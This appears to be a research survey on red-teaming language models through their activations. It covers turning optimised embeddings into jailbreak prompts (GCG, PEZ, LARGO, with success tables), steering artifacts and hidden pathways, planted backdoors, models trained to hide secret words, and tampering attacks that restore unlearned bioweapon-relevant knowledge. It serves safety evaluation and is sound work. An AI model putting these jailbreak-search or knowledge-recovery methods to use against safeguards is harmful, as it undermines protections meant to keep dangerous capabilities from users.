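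In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single vector that, when placed before a maths problem, kept a model from finishing its reasoning. The vector made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each step. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 problems, compared with 2% without it. When they rounded the vector to the nearest token to turn it into text, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

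They concluded that rounding moved the vector further than the attack could tolerate. To check, they optimised two vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The attack still worked near both ends of the line, so it tolerated some movement, but it failed after rounding at every point, including the ends.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the attack more tolerant by adding random noise to the vector during optimisation. The optimisation still succeeded when the noise in each number was 0.2, ten times the usual spread of the model's embedding values (0.02), but rounding failed as before. This may be because the noise is spread over many directions. If the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the noise has a total length of about 13 but typically moves the vector only about 0.2 towards or away from any particular token. An attack could tolerate that small shift and still fail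 when rounding moves the vector all the way to a token.

They also tried rounding the vector at regular intervals during the optimisation. The loss jumped each time and then recovered, but the jumps didn't shrink, so the search wasn't settling near a usable token. Other measures of distance didn't help, and neither did using ten vectors instead of one. They call translating such vectors into tokens an open challenge.

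### Searching with real tokens

Two methods from 2023 handle rounding during the search rather than at the end. One of them, PEZ, by Wen and colleagues, keeps both an unrounded vector and its nearest token. It computes the gradient at the token, since that is what the model will receive, and uses that gradient to move the unrounded vector.

The three-token example shows why keeping both is useful. Let the loss be half the squared distance to (0.6, 0.6), and start at the token (0, 0), where the gradient is (−0.6, −0.6). A step of one tenth of the gradient moves the vector to (0.06, 0.06). A method that rounds after every step returns to (0, 0) every time. PEZ keeps the small movement and adds the next one to it. After nine steps the vector is at (0.54, 0.54), which is closer to the other two tokens than to (0, 0), so the search moves to one of them. But none of the three tokens makes this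 attack work, so PEZ can't succeed either.

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ mainly on pictures. They searched for eight tokens that matched a given picture according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and gave those tokens to an image generator. On one large collection of web images, the generated pictures scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. Pictures generated from eight optimised vectors that didn't have to be tokens scored only 0.408, even though the generator used the same text encoder as CLIP. The unrestricted vectors had apparently become specialised to details of the CLIP score that didn't matter to the generator, so they transferred less well than real tokens.

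Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a real token at every position throughout the search. It uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if another token took the place of the current one:

L(new) ≈ L(old) + ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' embeddings. The method then runs the model on a selection of promising replacements and keeps the best. It can't rely on the estimates alone, because they are accurate only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one. In the three-token example, the loss at (0, 0) is 0.36. The estimate for moving to (1, 0) is 0.36 − 0.6 = −0.24, which is impossible for a squared distance, and the true value is 0.26.

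GCG searches for prompts that produce a target behaviour, so it doesn't need an attacked state. The prompts it finds are usually incoherent strings of tokens, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity, or how unlikely a text is under a language model.

### Having the model put the vector into words

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, use the attacked model itself to turn optimised vectors into text. They place a set of vectors after a harmful request and optimise them until the model is likely to comply, then have the same model put them into words. They add the resulting text to the request and check whether the model complies. If it doesn't, they optimise again, starting from the embeddings of that text, and repeat the process.

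This method usually found more working prompts than older methods. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests for which each method found a working prompt. AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from ones that people wrote, and AdvPrompter uses a separate model trained to write them.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39.0 | 20.0 | 54.5 |
| AutoDAN | 18.0 | 7.0 | 76.0 |
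| AdvPrompter | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| LARGO | 42.0 | 51.0 | 79.0 |

The grading is fairly crude. An answer counts as a success if it contains keywords from the request and no standard refusal phrase, so an answer that mentions the subject without giving any real help might pass. Li and colleagues checked these grades against a language model's.

LARGO's texts are much more natural than GCG's, with average perplexities between 26 and 65, compared with about 3,000 to 4,600 for GCG. Many read like harmless passages on subjects unrelated to the request. Such a passage works as a prompt, but it seems unlikely to be an accurate description of vectors meant to make the model comply. The procedure doesn't require accuracy, because it checks the model's answer, not whether the text produces activations close to the attacked ones.

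### Recovering a prompt that exists

Projection is much easier when the state came from a real prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover ten-token prompts from the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. Their method works from left to right, like SipIt. At each position, it uses the gradient to adjust a made-up embedding until the model's state matches the target. It then tests the nearest real tokens and keeps the first one that reproduces the state.

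On web text, the method recovered the entire prompt in 35% of cases with the setting that used the least computation, 66.9% with the standard setting and 97.5% with the most thorough one. The most thorough setting could test up to 10,000 tokens at each position, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. On Wikipedia text, the setting that used the least computation recovered only 10% of prompts. SipIt, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the methods, and was at least 27 times as fast.

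Most of the mistakes involved common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma. Their embeddings are close together, so a small error in the optimised vector is enough to make rounding pick the wrong token, even when a perfect answer exists. Rarer words have more space around them and were easier to recover.

Mistakes are easy to detect. If every token is right, the recovered prompt reproduces the target states almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the accumulated error grows until it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. Someone who has never seen the original prompt can therefore tell whether the search succeeded.

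A tester with an altered state has no such check. For the kinds of steering covered by the theorems in the previous section, almost surely no prompt produces the altered state exactly, so some error will remain however good the search is. A large error could mean that the search missed a good prompt or that none exists. Even if the error is small, the tester has to run the prompt to see what the model does.

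Choosing tokens from left to right also becomes less reliable, because the closest token at the first position might rule out a better overall match.

### Describing a state in words

Another approach is to train a model to translate activations into language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of tasks that included classification, guessing nearby words and answering questions about hidden instructions.

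One test of the oracle used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It could also interpret differences between activations, although it had never been trained on them. For example, after a model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the oracle could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the difference between that model's activations and the original model's on an innocuous prompt.

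A tester could give an oracle the edit δ in the same way, since δ is also a difference between two states. But the oracle rescales every vector to a standard length, so it would give the same answer for a tiny edit that has no effect and a large edit in the same direction that makes the model fail.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines these blind spots for particular concepts and distinguishes the presence of a concept in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words.

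Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. With h for the activation, z for the description and R for the reconstructor, the training minimises

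‖h − R(z)‖²

This method produces a text from which the state can be approximately recovered, but only by the reconstructor. If we gave the original model that text as a prompt, we would get the activations of a model reading a description, which could be quite different from the state described. The method therefore doesn't necessarily solve the projection problem.

The descriptions also account for only 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so a small edit could be lost in the rest. Suppose the average squared distance of an activation from the mean is 100. If the descriptions account for 70% of the variation, the average squared error is 30, or a distance of about 5.5. An edit smaller than that might leave no trace in the description.

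A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep the text readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalising it for changing its style too much.

A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, describes a system trained on a small Qwen model with those initial summaries made deliberately false. It accounted for 68% of the variation in activations, almost as much as the 70% for a system that started from honest summaries. But a language model judged 99.3% of the first system's claims implausible. Even for the system that started from honest summaries, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end of training. Larger models may do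 better. The post cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about general themes held up, but only 24% of claims about details did.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing a state from a text shows only that the text identifies the state. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a similar system built by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the translation into text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

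The descriptions do contain information from the activations, though, and aren't just paraphrases of text the verbalizer has inferred the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to conceal different words. When the models read the same text, their activations led to different descriptions, which named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model was better at identifying attributes such as an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question.

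Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are connected to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The steering worked about half the time.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method to differences between activations, which brings it closer to describing an edit. But the verbalizers were trained on states that ordinary text produces, so their descriptions of an attacked state could be less accurate. A tester can still use these descriptions as ideas for prompts. If one mentions a fictional setting, the tester can write prompts with such a setting and see whether the model fails.

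### The same failure by another route

A prompt that triggers the failure shows that a user can cause it, but the prompt may work differently from the edit. Suppose an edit stops a model from refusing by weakening the activations that mark a request as harmful. A text search might find a prompt that presents the request as part of a story. This prompt could leave those activations at full strength, with later layers treating fiction as an exception. Training the model to withstand the edit might then not stop the prompt from working.

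To check whether the prompt and the edit depend on the same mechanism, the tester can measure how the prompt changes the activations and compare that change with δ. A more direct test is to reverse the relevant part of the change while the model processes the prompt. If the model refuses again, the mechanism is probably the same.

Another useful check is to run the same text search without starting from the attacked state. If this search finds working prompts just as often, the attack on the activations didn't help the tester find them.

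### When the search fails

If no prompt turns up, the tester has learned only that one search failed with the time and method available. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-13B, AutoDAN found prompts for 14 of the 200 requests and LARGO found prompts for 102. By their method of grading, AutoDAN therefore missed a working prompt for at least 88 requests. Working prompts may also exist for some of the 98 requests where LARGO found none.

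A failed search is stronger evidence if the same search usually succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a suitable prompt exists or doesn't, and let r be the chance that the search finds one if it exists. After a failure, the probability that a prompt exists is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

At GPT-2's recovery rates, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 47% when r is 10%, to 25% when r is 66.9%, and to about 2% when r is 97.5%.

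Those rates are for natural states, and r is probably lower for altered ones. To estimate r for altered states, testers need cases where they know a prompt exists. They could use models with planted backdoors, attack the activations without the trigger, and count how often the projection finds the trigger or another prompt with the same effect. This estimate might be too high for failures that nobody planted, since a backdoor's trigger is often just a short keyword.

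## When is a failure an artifact of an unnatural internal state?

If an edit makes a model misbehave but no search finds a prompt that does the same, the edit may have created the failure. The strongest argument for this is that training shapes a network only through the states that its training inputs produce. Training doesn't determine what the later layers do with other states, so an edit can activate mechanisms that no ordinary input uses. The model might then give a fluent, harmful answer every time, but this would teach the tester very little about the model beyond how it responds to that edit.

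### Normal values in an unnatural combination

Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, and every ordinary input gives them values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. A later unit fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, so no ordinary input activates it. An edit that moves the state from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) raises the sum to 1.8, and the unit fires.

Both values are within their ordinary range, so clipping each activation to that range would leave this edit exactly as it is.

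Researchers can put a model into an unnatural state without any adversarial search. Activation patching, a common method, copies part of one prompt's activations into the model's processing of another prompt. Copying h2 from the natural state (0.1, 0.9) into the natural state (0.9, 0.1) gives the unnatural state (0.9, 0.9). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any shape of the natural region, some swap of this kind produces a state outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which contains every combination of the values allowed for each coordinate. The paper also measures three popular kinds of edit in real models, including the difference-of-means vectors used for steering, and finds that all three shift activations away from their natural distribution.

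### Hidden pathways and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues define a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an edit. In their example, four activations feed three units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, or zero if that result is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero.

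The steering vector is the average class-A state minus the average class-B state, which comes to (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The researchers add it to both class-B states.

| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
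| Class B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network answer "A" on both inputs. On the first, it does so only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both results as evidence of how the network recognises class A.

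An edit can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which makes no difference in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues illustrate this by extending their network with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. After steering on the first input, class A scores 0.25 and class C scores c − 0.5, so the answer changes from A to C once c exceeds 0.75. Without steering, the answer becomes C only once c exceeds 1.25. A tester who tried only contexts below 0.75 would conclude that the edit only changes the answer from B to A. Ruling out dormant changes would require checking every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

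But many unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the edit doesn't change that layer's result. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes dormant changes. In practice, they test an edit by isolating its unnatural part, adding that part to ordinary states and checking whether the output changes.

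They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. An edit that works through a hidden pathway is poor evidence of how the model normally behaves, but good evidence that someone who can edit the model can control it. They acknowledge having no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

### The dispute over patching one direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) constructed a case where an edit produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They studied patching along a single direction, which changes a state's component in that direction to match that of another prompt's state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

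Their toy network copies an input x to its output through three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation therefore doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that weights the first two activations equally. The state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, although the third activation, which carries the signal, is still 1. The patch works because the first activation differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction turns that difference into a change in the second activation.

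They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching an entire feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but patching along one learned direction within that layer removed 46.7% of the preference. When they took out the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero, the patch removed only 13.5%. For a direction learned in the residual stream, a similar subtraction reduced the effect much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. A value above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

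Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that nothing keeps natural activations out of the directions that later matrices ignore, so even a good explanation can fail the subtraction test. They apply the test to the third activation in the toy network, which does carry the signal. After the subtraction, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch loses 80% of its effect.

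That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled after subtracting part of the direction, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues claim that restoring the original length would make the loss even larger, but it actually brings the output back to 5. Rescaling also fully restores the misleading direction's effect. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the honest direction keeps 20%. The test can't identify the misleading direction in this network with or without rescaling, so the example supports their conclusion despite the error.

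Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction learned in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The measure of preference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name goes from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one decision, so three components with this much influence would be enough to reverse it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues find it unsurprising that an optimiser can find a direction that produces the one answer it was trained on, and would test directions on facts left out of training.

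An attack optimised to get one harmful answer from one prompt is open to the same criticism. A vector that also works on prompts it wasn't optimised on is better evidence about the model, although it could still work by activating the same hidden pathway every time.

### Measuring how natural a state is

Testers who try to avoid the problem by rejecting edits that go too far from ordinary states need a suitable measure of distance. Distance from the average state is unsuitable because an unnatural state can be closer to the average than a natural one is. In the example where h1 + h2 = 1, the average is (0.5, 0.5). The edited state (0.9, 0.9) is 0.57 away from it, while the natural state (1, 0) is 0.71 away.

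Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after whitening, corrects for this. Suppose the natural states are spread evenly along the line, with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and vary slightly across it, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then (1, 0) is 1.7 standard deviations from the average, and (0.9, 0.9) is 11.

Mahalanobis distance works well when the natural states form a single cloud, roughly like a stretched ball. If they formed a ring, the empty centre would have a distance of zero.

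A convex hull has the same weakness, because it contains every weighted average of the natural states, including the empty centre if they form a ring. Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited state to the closest point in the hull of the intended class. In their network this removes the effect of steering, which they take to confirm that the effect came from an unnatural state. But both steered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural class-A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A. The projection therefore also cancels the edit on the second class-B input, which had worked through unit 1, just as the first natural class-A input does. So an effect can disappear under projection even if it used an ordinary mechanism.

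Nearest-neighbour methods measure how far a state is from the closest recorded natural state, so they would flag the centre of the ring. They need a large collection of examples, because an ordinary state can look unusual if the collection contains nothing like it.

A generative model can learn the shape of the natural region from data. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic examples, on a language model's activations (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026). According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), they use it to move steered activations back towards the region it has learned. In principle, such a model could represent a ring or a much more complicated shape. But it still depends on its training examples, and could turn the state from a rare prompt into a more ordinary one.

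All of these measures are computed on the state where the edit takes place, so they don't show whether the unnatural part affects the output. If the two-activation example had a third activation that later layers don't use, an edit could set it to 1,000 without changing the output, but the state would be extreme by every distance.

The *reward-lens* toolkit (Nadaf, 2026), built for studying the models that score answers during training, tries to solve this by combining a Mahalanobis check with the size of the change in the score. It labels an unnatural patch harmless if the change is small and pernicious if it is large. This would be a poor rule for judging attacks. An adversary selects edits for their large effect, so the rule would label every successful attack with an unusual state pernicious, even if the attack worked through the model's normal mechanism. The rule could also label a dormant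 change harmless.

### Planting false pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which edits succeed by the wrong route, so detectors are hard to test. Liu and Chen got around this by planting false pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds to a direction in a later layer, with a threshold slightly above the highest value reached by any of their test prompts. The units stay inactive on all of those prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged, but an edit that overshoots can activate them.

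They then ran about 1.4 million edits, most meant to change "he" to "she" or a singular verb to a plural, or the reverse. They compared the results when the planted units were on with the results when they were off. If an edit succeeded only with the units on, it had reached the right answer by the wrong mechanism.

Some planted pathways are easy to see because they push individual neurons outside their normal range. A type that is harder to see spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its range, so only the combination is unnatural, as with (0.9, 0.9).

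Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, checks what happens after the edited state rather than the state itself. It reruns the model with the edit in place but restricts later neurons to the range they show on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. If the model's preference for its answer shrinks a lot, the edit's effect depended on unnatural activity. A second version first moves the activations in each later layer onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural ones, which can also correct unnatural combinations of activations.

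The scores below cover only successful edits. A score is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all models and both tasks. The false-alarm rates come from a separate test on a small artificial network, with each detector set to catch 90% of the pernicious edits.

| Detector | Score, visible in single neurons | Score, visible only in combinations | False alarms on harmless edits |
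|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 | 94.8% |
| Distance from a surface through nearby states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 | 93.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 | 99.6% |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 | 4.0% |
| Restricting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.0% |
| Restricting them after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 | not tested |

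Nearest-neighbour distance often did worse than guessing, because edits that used the planted false pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through such a pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If that is right, a tester who kept only the least unusual edits might keep the misleading ones. Liu and Chen didn't test Luo and colleagues' generative model, but they point out that it also evaluates the state where the edit is made.

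The high scores for restricting later neurons somewhat overstate how well it works. For one type of planted pathway, the restriction does nearly the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the right answer. The combinations are a fairer test, and no method was reliable on them across every model and task.

Optimisation made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes from DAS-trained directions depended mostly on those pathways. They were easier for gradient descent to find than the model's own mechanism. An adversary searching for harmful behaviour also uses the gradient and has no reason to prefer natural mechanisms.

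Testers can penalise the optimiser for producing unnatural activity. When Liu and Chen did this for later layers of GPT-2, the share of pronoun successes that relied on the visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes used the planted units, even with the penalty.

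In the original models, which had no planted pathways, very few successes (at most 0.8% for standard edits) appeared to depend on individual neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where about 30% of the successes on verbs seemed to depend on such neurons when the search couldn't use the most obvious directions. These results suggest that hidden pathways are less common than the artifact argument might imply, but the check could detect only one kind. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the cases visible in individual neurons and at most 2.6% of those hidden in combinations of neurons. These tests covered only simple grammatical choices, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to attacks on a model's refusals.

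### Comparing an edit with what a prompt does

Instead of measuring distance from ordinary states, a tester can compare an edit with the change that a real prompt makes. *Steer Like the LLM* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers had a model write an answer with an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They then gave the model the same answer to process without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result is the prompt's own effect at every token, which they compare with the effect of steering:

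relative error = ‖prompt's change − steering's change‖ / ‖prompt's change‖

Without steering, the error is 1. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the same steering vector at every token in one layer raised the error above 1 in that layer, so the steered states resembled the prompted ones less than the unsteered states did. In later layers, the error dropped below 1. Those layers had apparently turned part of an unnatural edit into something closer to the effect of a prompt, which is another reason not to judge an edit only by the state it creates at the edited layer.

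Ordinary steering imitates the prompt poorly, partly because the prompt affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The researchers therefore trained a replacement that uses the activations at each token to set the steering strength there. When it acted on every layer, it matched the prompt's effect from layer 10 onwards more closely than differently worded instructions with the same purpose did.

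The method also worked better than a constant vector trained in the same way. On three personality traits in the same Llama model, at the level of coherence that prompting achieved, the token-by-token version in one layer scored 66.8 for expressing the trait, compared with 57.4 for the constant vector. The version that acted on every layer scored 92.5, about the same as the 91.5 for prompting. But for some formatting instructions, pushing in a single direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect, no matter how well the method set the strength.

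An edit that closely matches a prompt's effect is hard to dismiss as unnatural. But the comparison needs a prompt that already produces the behaviour, and a latent search is most useful when nobody has found such a prompt.

### Unusual prompts also produce unusual states

Every measure of naturalness depends on a sample of inputs, and the inputs that developers worry about most are missing from that sample. Suppose that h1 measures how strongly a text reads as fiction, h2 measures how strongly it reads as a sincere request, and the two add up to 1 for every prompt in the sample. Then someone asks for working instructions in the middle of a story, and the activations are (0.9, 0.9). A later unit that had never fired on the sample now fires, and the model complies. If a tester had already found this failure by editing activations and dismissed it because the state was unnatural, they would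 have missed a real jailbreak.

The planted pathways in Liu and Chen's experiment have the same ambiguity. Their thresholds are only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value on the test prompts, which came from a few templates such as "The king from Paris said that". Ordinary text on another subject might exceed these thresholds, and the pathways would then be rare but not artificial. Liu and Chen acknowledge that they estimated the natural ranges from the same templates they edited, and that a separate sample would be a stricter standard.

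A backdoor is also inactive on every test prompt and active when its trigger appears. If its activity falls outside the recorded ranges, a detector built to catch hidden pathways will flag it for the same reason it flags a planted unit. I think a tester should respond to such a flag by looking for inputs that activate the pathway, rather than discarding the failure.

Researchers can look for inputs that trigger the pathway by recording activations on a much wider range of text, including known jailbreaks, other languages, very long conversations and gibberish. If any of these inputs activates the suspicious unit or produces the combination, text can reach the pathway. If none does, an input outside the sample still might. Only a limit that holds for every possible input, such as a proven bound on how far a model's layers can move a state, would rule that out.

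## Do failures found in activations predict failures found with prompts?

A tester who makes a model fail by editing its activations may never find out whether some prompt causes the same failure. But if the models that fail most easily under edits also fail most easily on untried prompts, testers could still use edits to estimate how vulnerable a model is, even if no prompt reproduces those edits. The non-surjectivity theorems don't settle whether the two kinds of failure vary together across models.

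### Testing beyond the expected load

Prompt tests find only some of the ways a model can fail, so the worst result is a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore propose adding "model tampering attacks", which change a model's activations or weights and let the tester do more than any chatbot user can. They follow the engineering principle of testing safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet in use, just as architects design a building to hold several times the weight it will carry.

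One reply is that a load test applies the same kind of force that the structure will meet in use, while an activation edit differs in kind from a prompt. A floor that holds forty people will hold ten, because ten people press on it in the same way with less force. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain implant that moves a muscle by stimulating it from outside. Moving a patient's arm this way isn't evidence that anyone could persuade the patient to move it.

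The reply doesn't rule out the method, since engineers sometimes do test with a different kind of stress. Manufacturers run electronic parts at high temperatures for weeks to estimate how long the parts will last at normal temperatures. They can do this because they have measured how failures under heat relate to failures in ordinary use. Che and colleagues tried to measure the equivalent relation for language models.

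### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one public model, for a total of 65. They tested the knowledge with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio, on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score 25%. They measured an attack's success by how many percentage points it added back to a model's score.

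Five of the attacks used prompts. Four searched for text automatically, and the fifth was a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two edited activations, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5, with a limit on the length of the edit. The other four changed the weights. One deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

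Every attack had to use the same prompt or the same edit for every question. Fort's experiments showed that an edit fitted to one input can control the output, so a right answer might come from the edit itself rather than from the model's knowledge.

Where either activation attack restored more of the lost knowledge, the prompt attacks tended to restore more of it too. But the prompt attacks generally correlated more strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97) than with the tampering attacks.

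Even these correlations could overstate the connection. Versions of a model saved during the same training run are closely related, and Che and colleagues warn that their 65 data points aren't independent. Their measure of success may also inflate the correlations. A version saved early in training has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while a later version has lost more, so any attack can potentially restore more. This would produce a correlation even between attacks that have nothing else in common. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had unlearned more successfully, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

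A harder test used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff kept its details from the other researchers. The correlations were weaker for this attack. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still predicted its success fairly clearly, although neither is designed to restore the biology knowledge the model had lost. The activation attacks are optimised to restore that knowledge, but they did not clearly predict the attack's success.

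Tampering attacks were more useful when combined with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks on each model to predict the success of the best other prompt attack. They left out one unlearning method at a time to test whether the predictions held for unfamiliar models. Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The five best sets of three attacks all included at least one tampering attack. The embedding attack appeared in two of these sets and the layer-5 attack in none. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

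Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) took this as evidence that the attacks exploit similar mechanisms. The paper itself interprets the weaker correlations between tampering and prompt attacks as a sign that the two work through different mechanisms. Neither inference is secure, because two attacks can succeed on the same models for unrelated reasons if those models have the most capability left to recover.

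### Fine-tuning as an upper limit

The fine-tuning results support a different claim, that fine-tuning restores at least as much knowledge as any prompt. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60. Casper concludes that evaluators should use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how vulnerable a model is to prompts, even if outsiders will never have access to its weights.

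A cautious estimate can still be far from the truth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the most successful version of each unlearned model before any attack, after the best prompt attack, and after the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective kind of tampering.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
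| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

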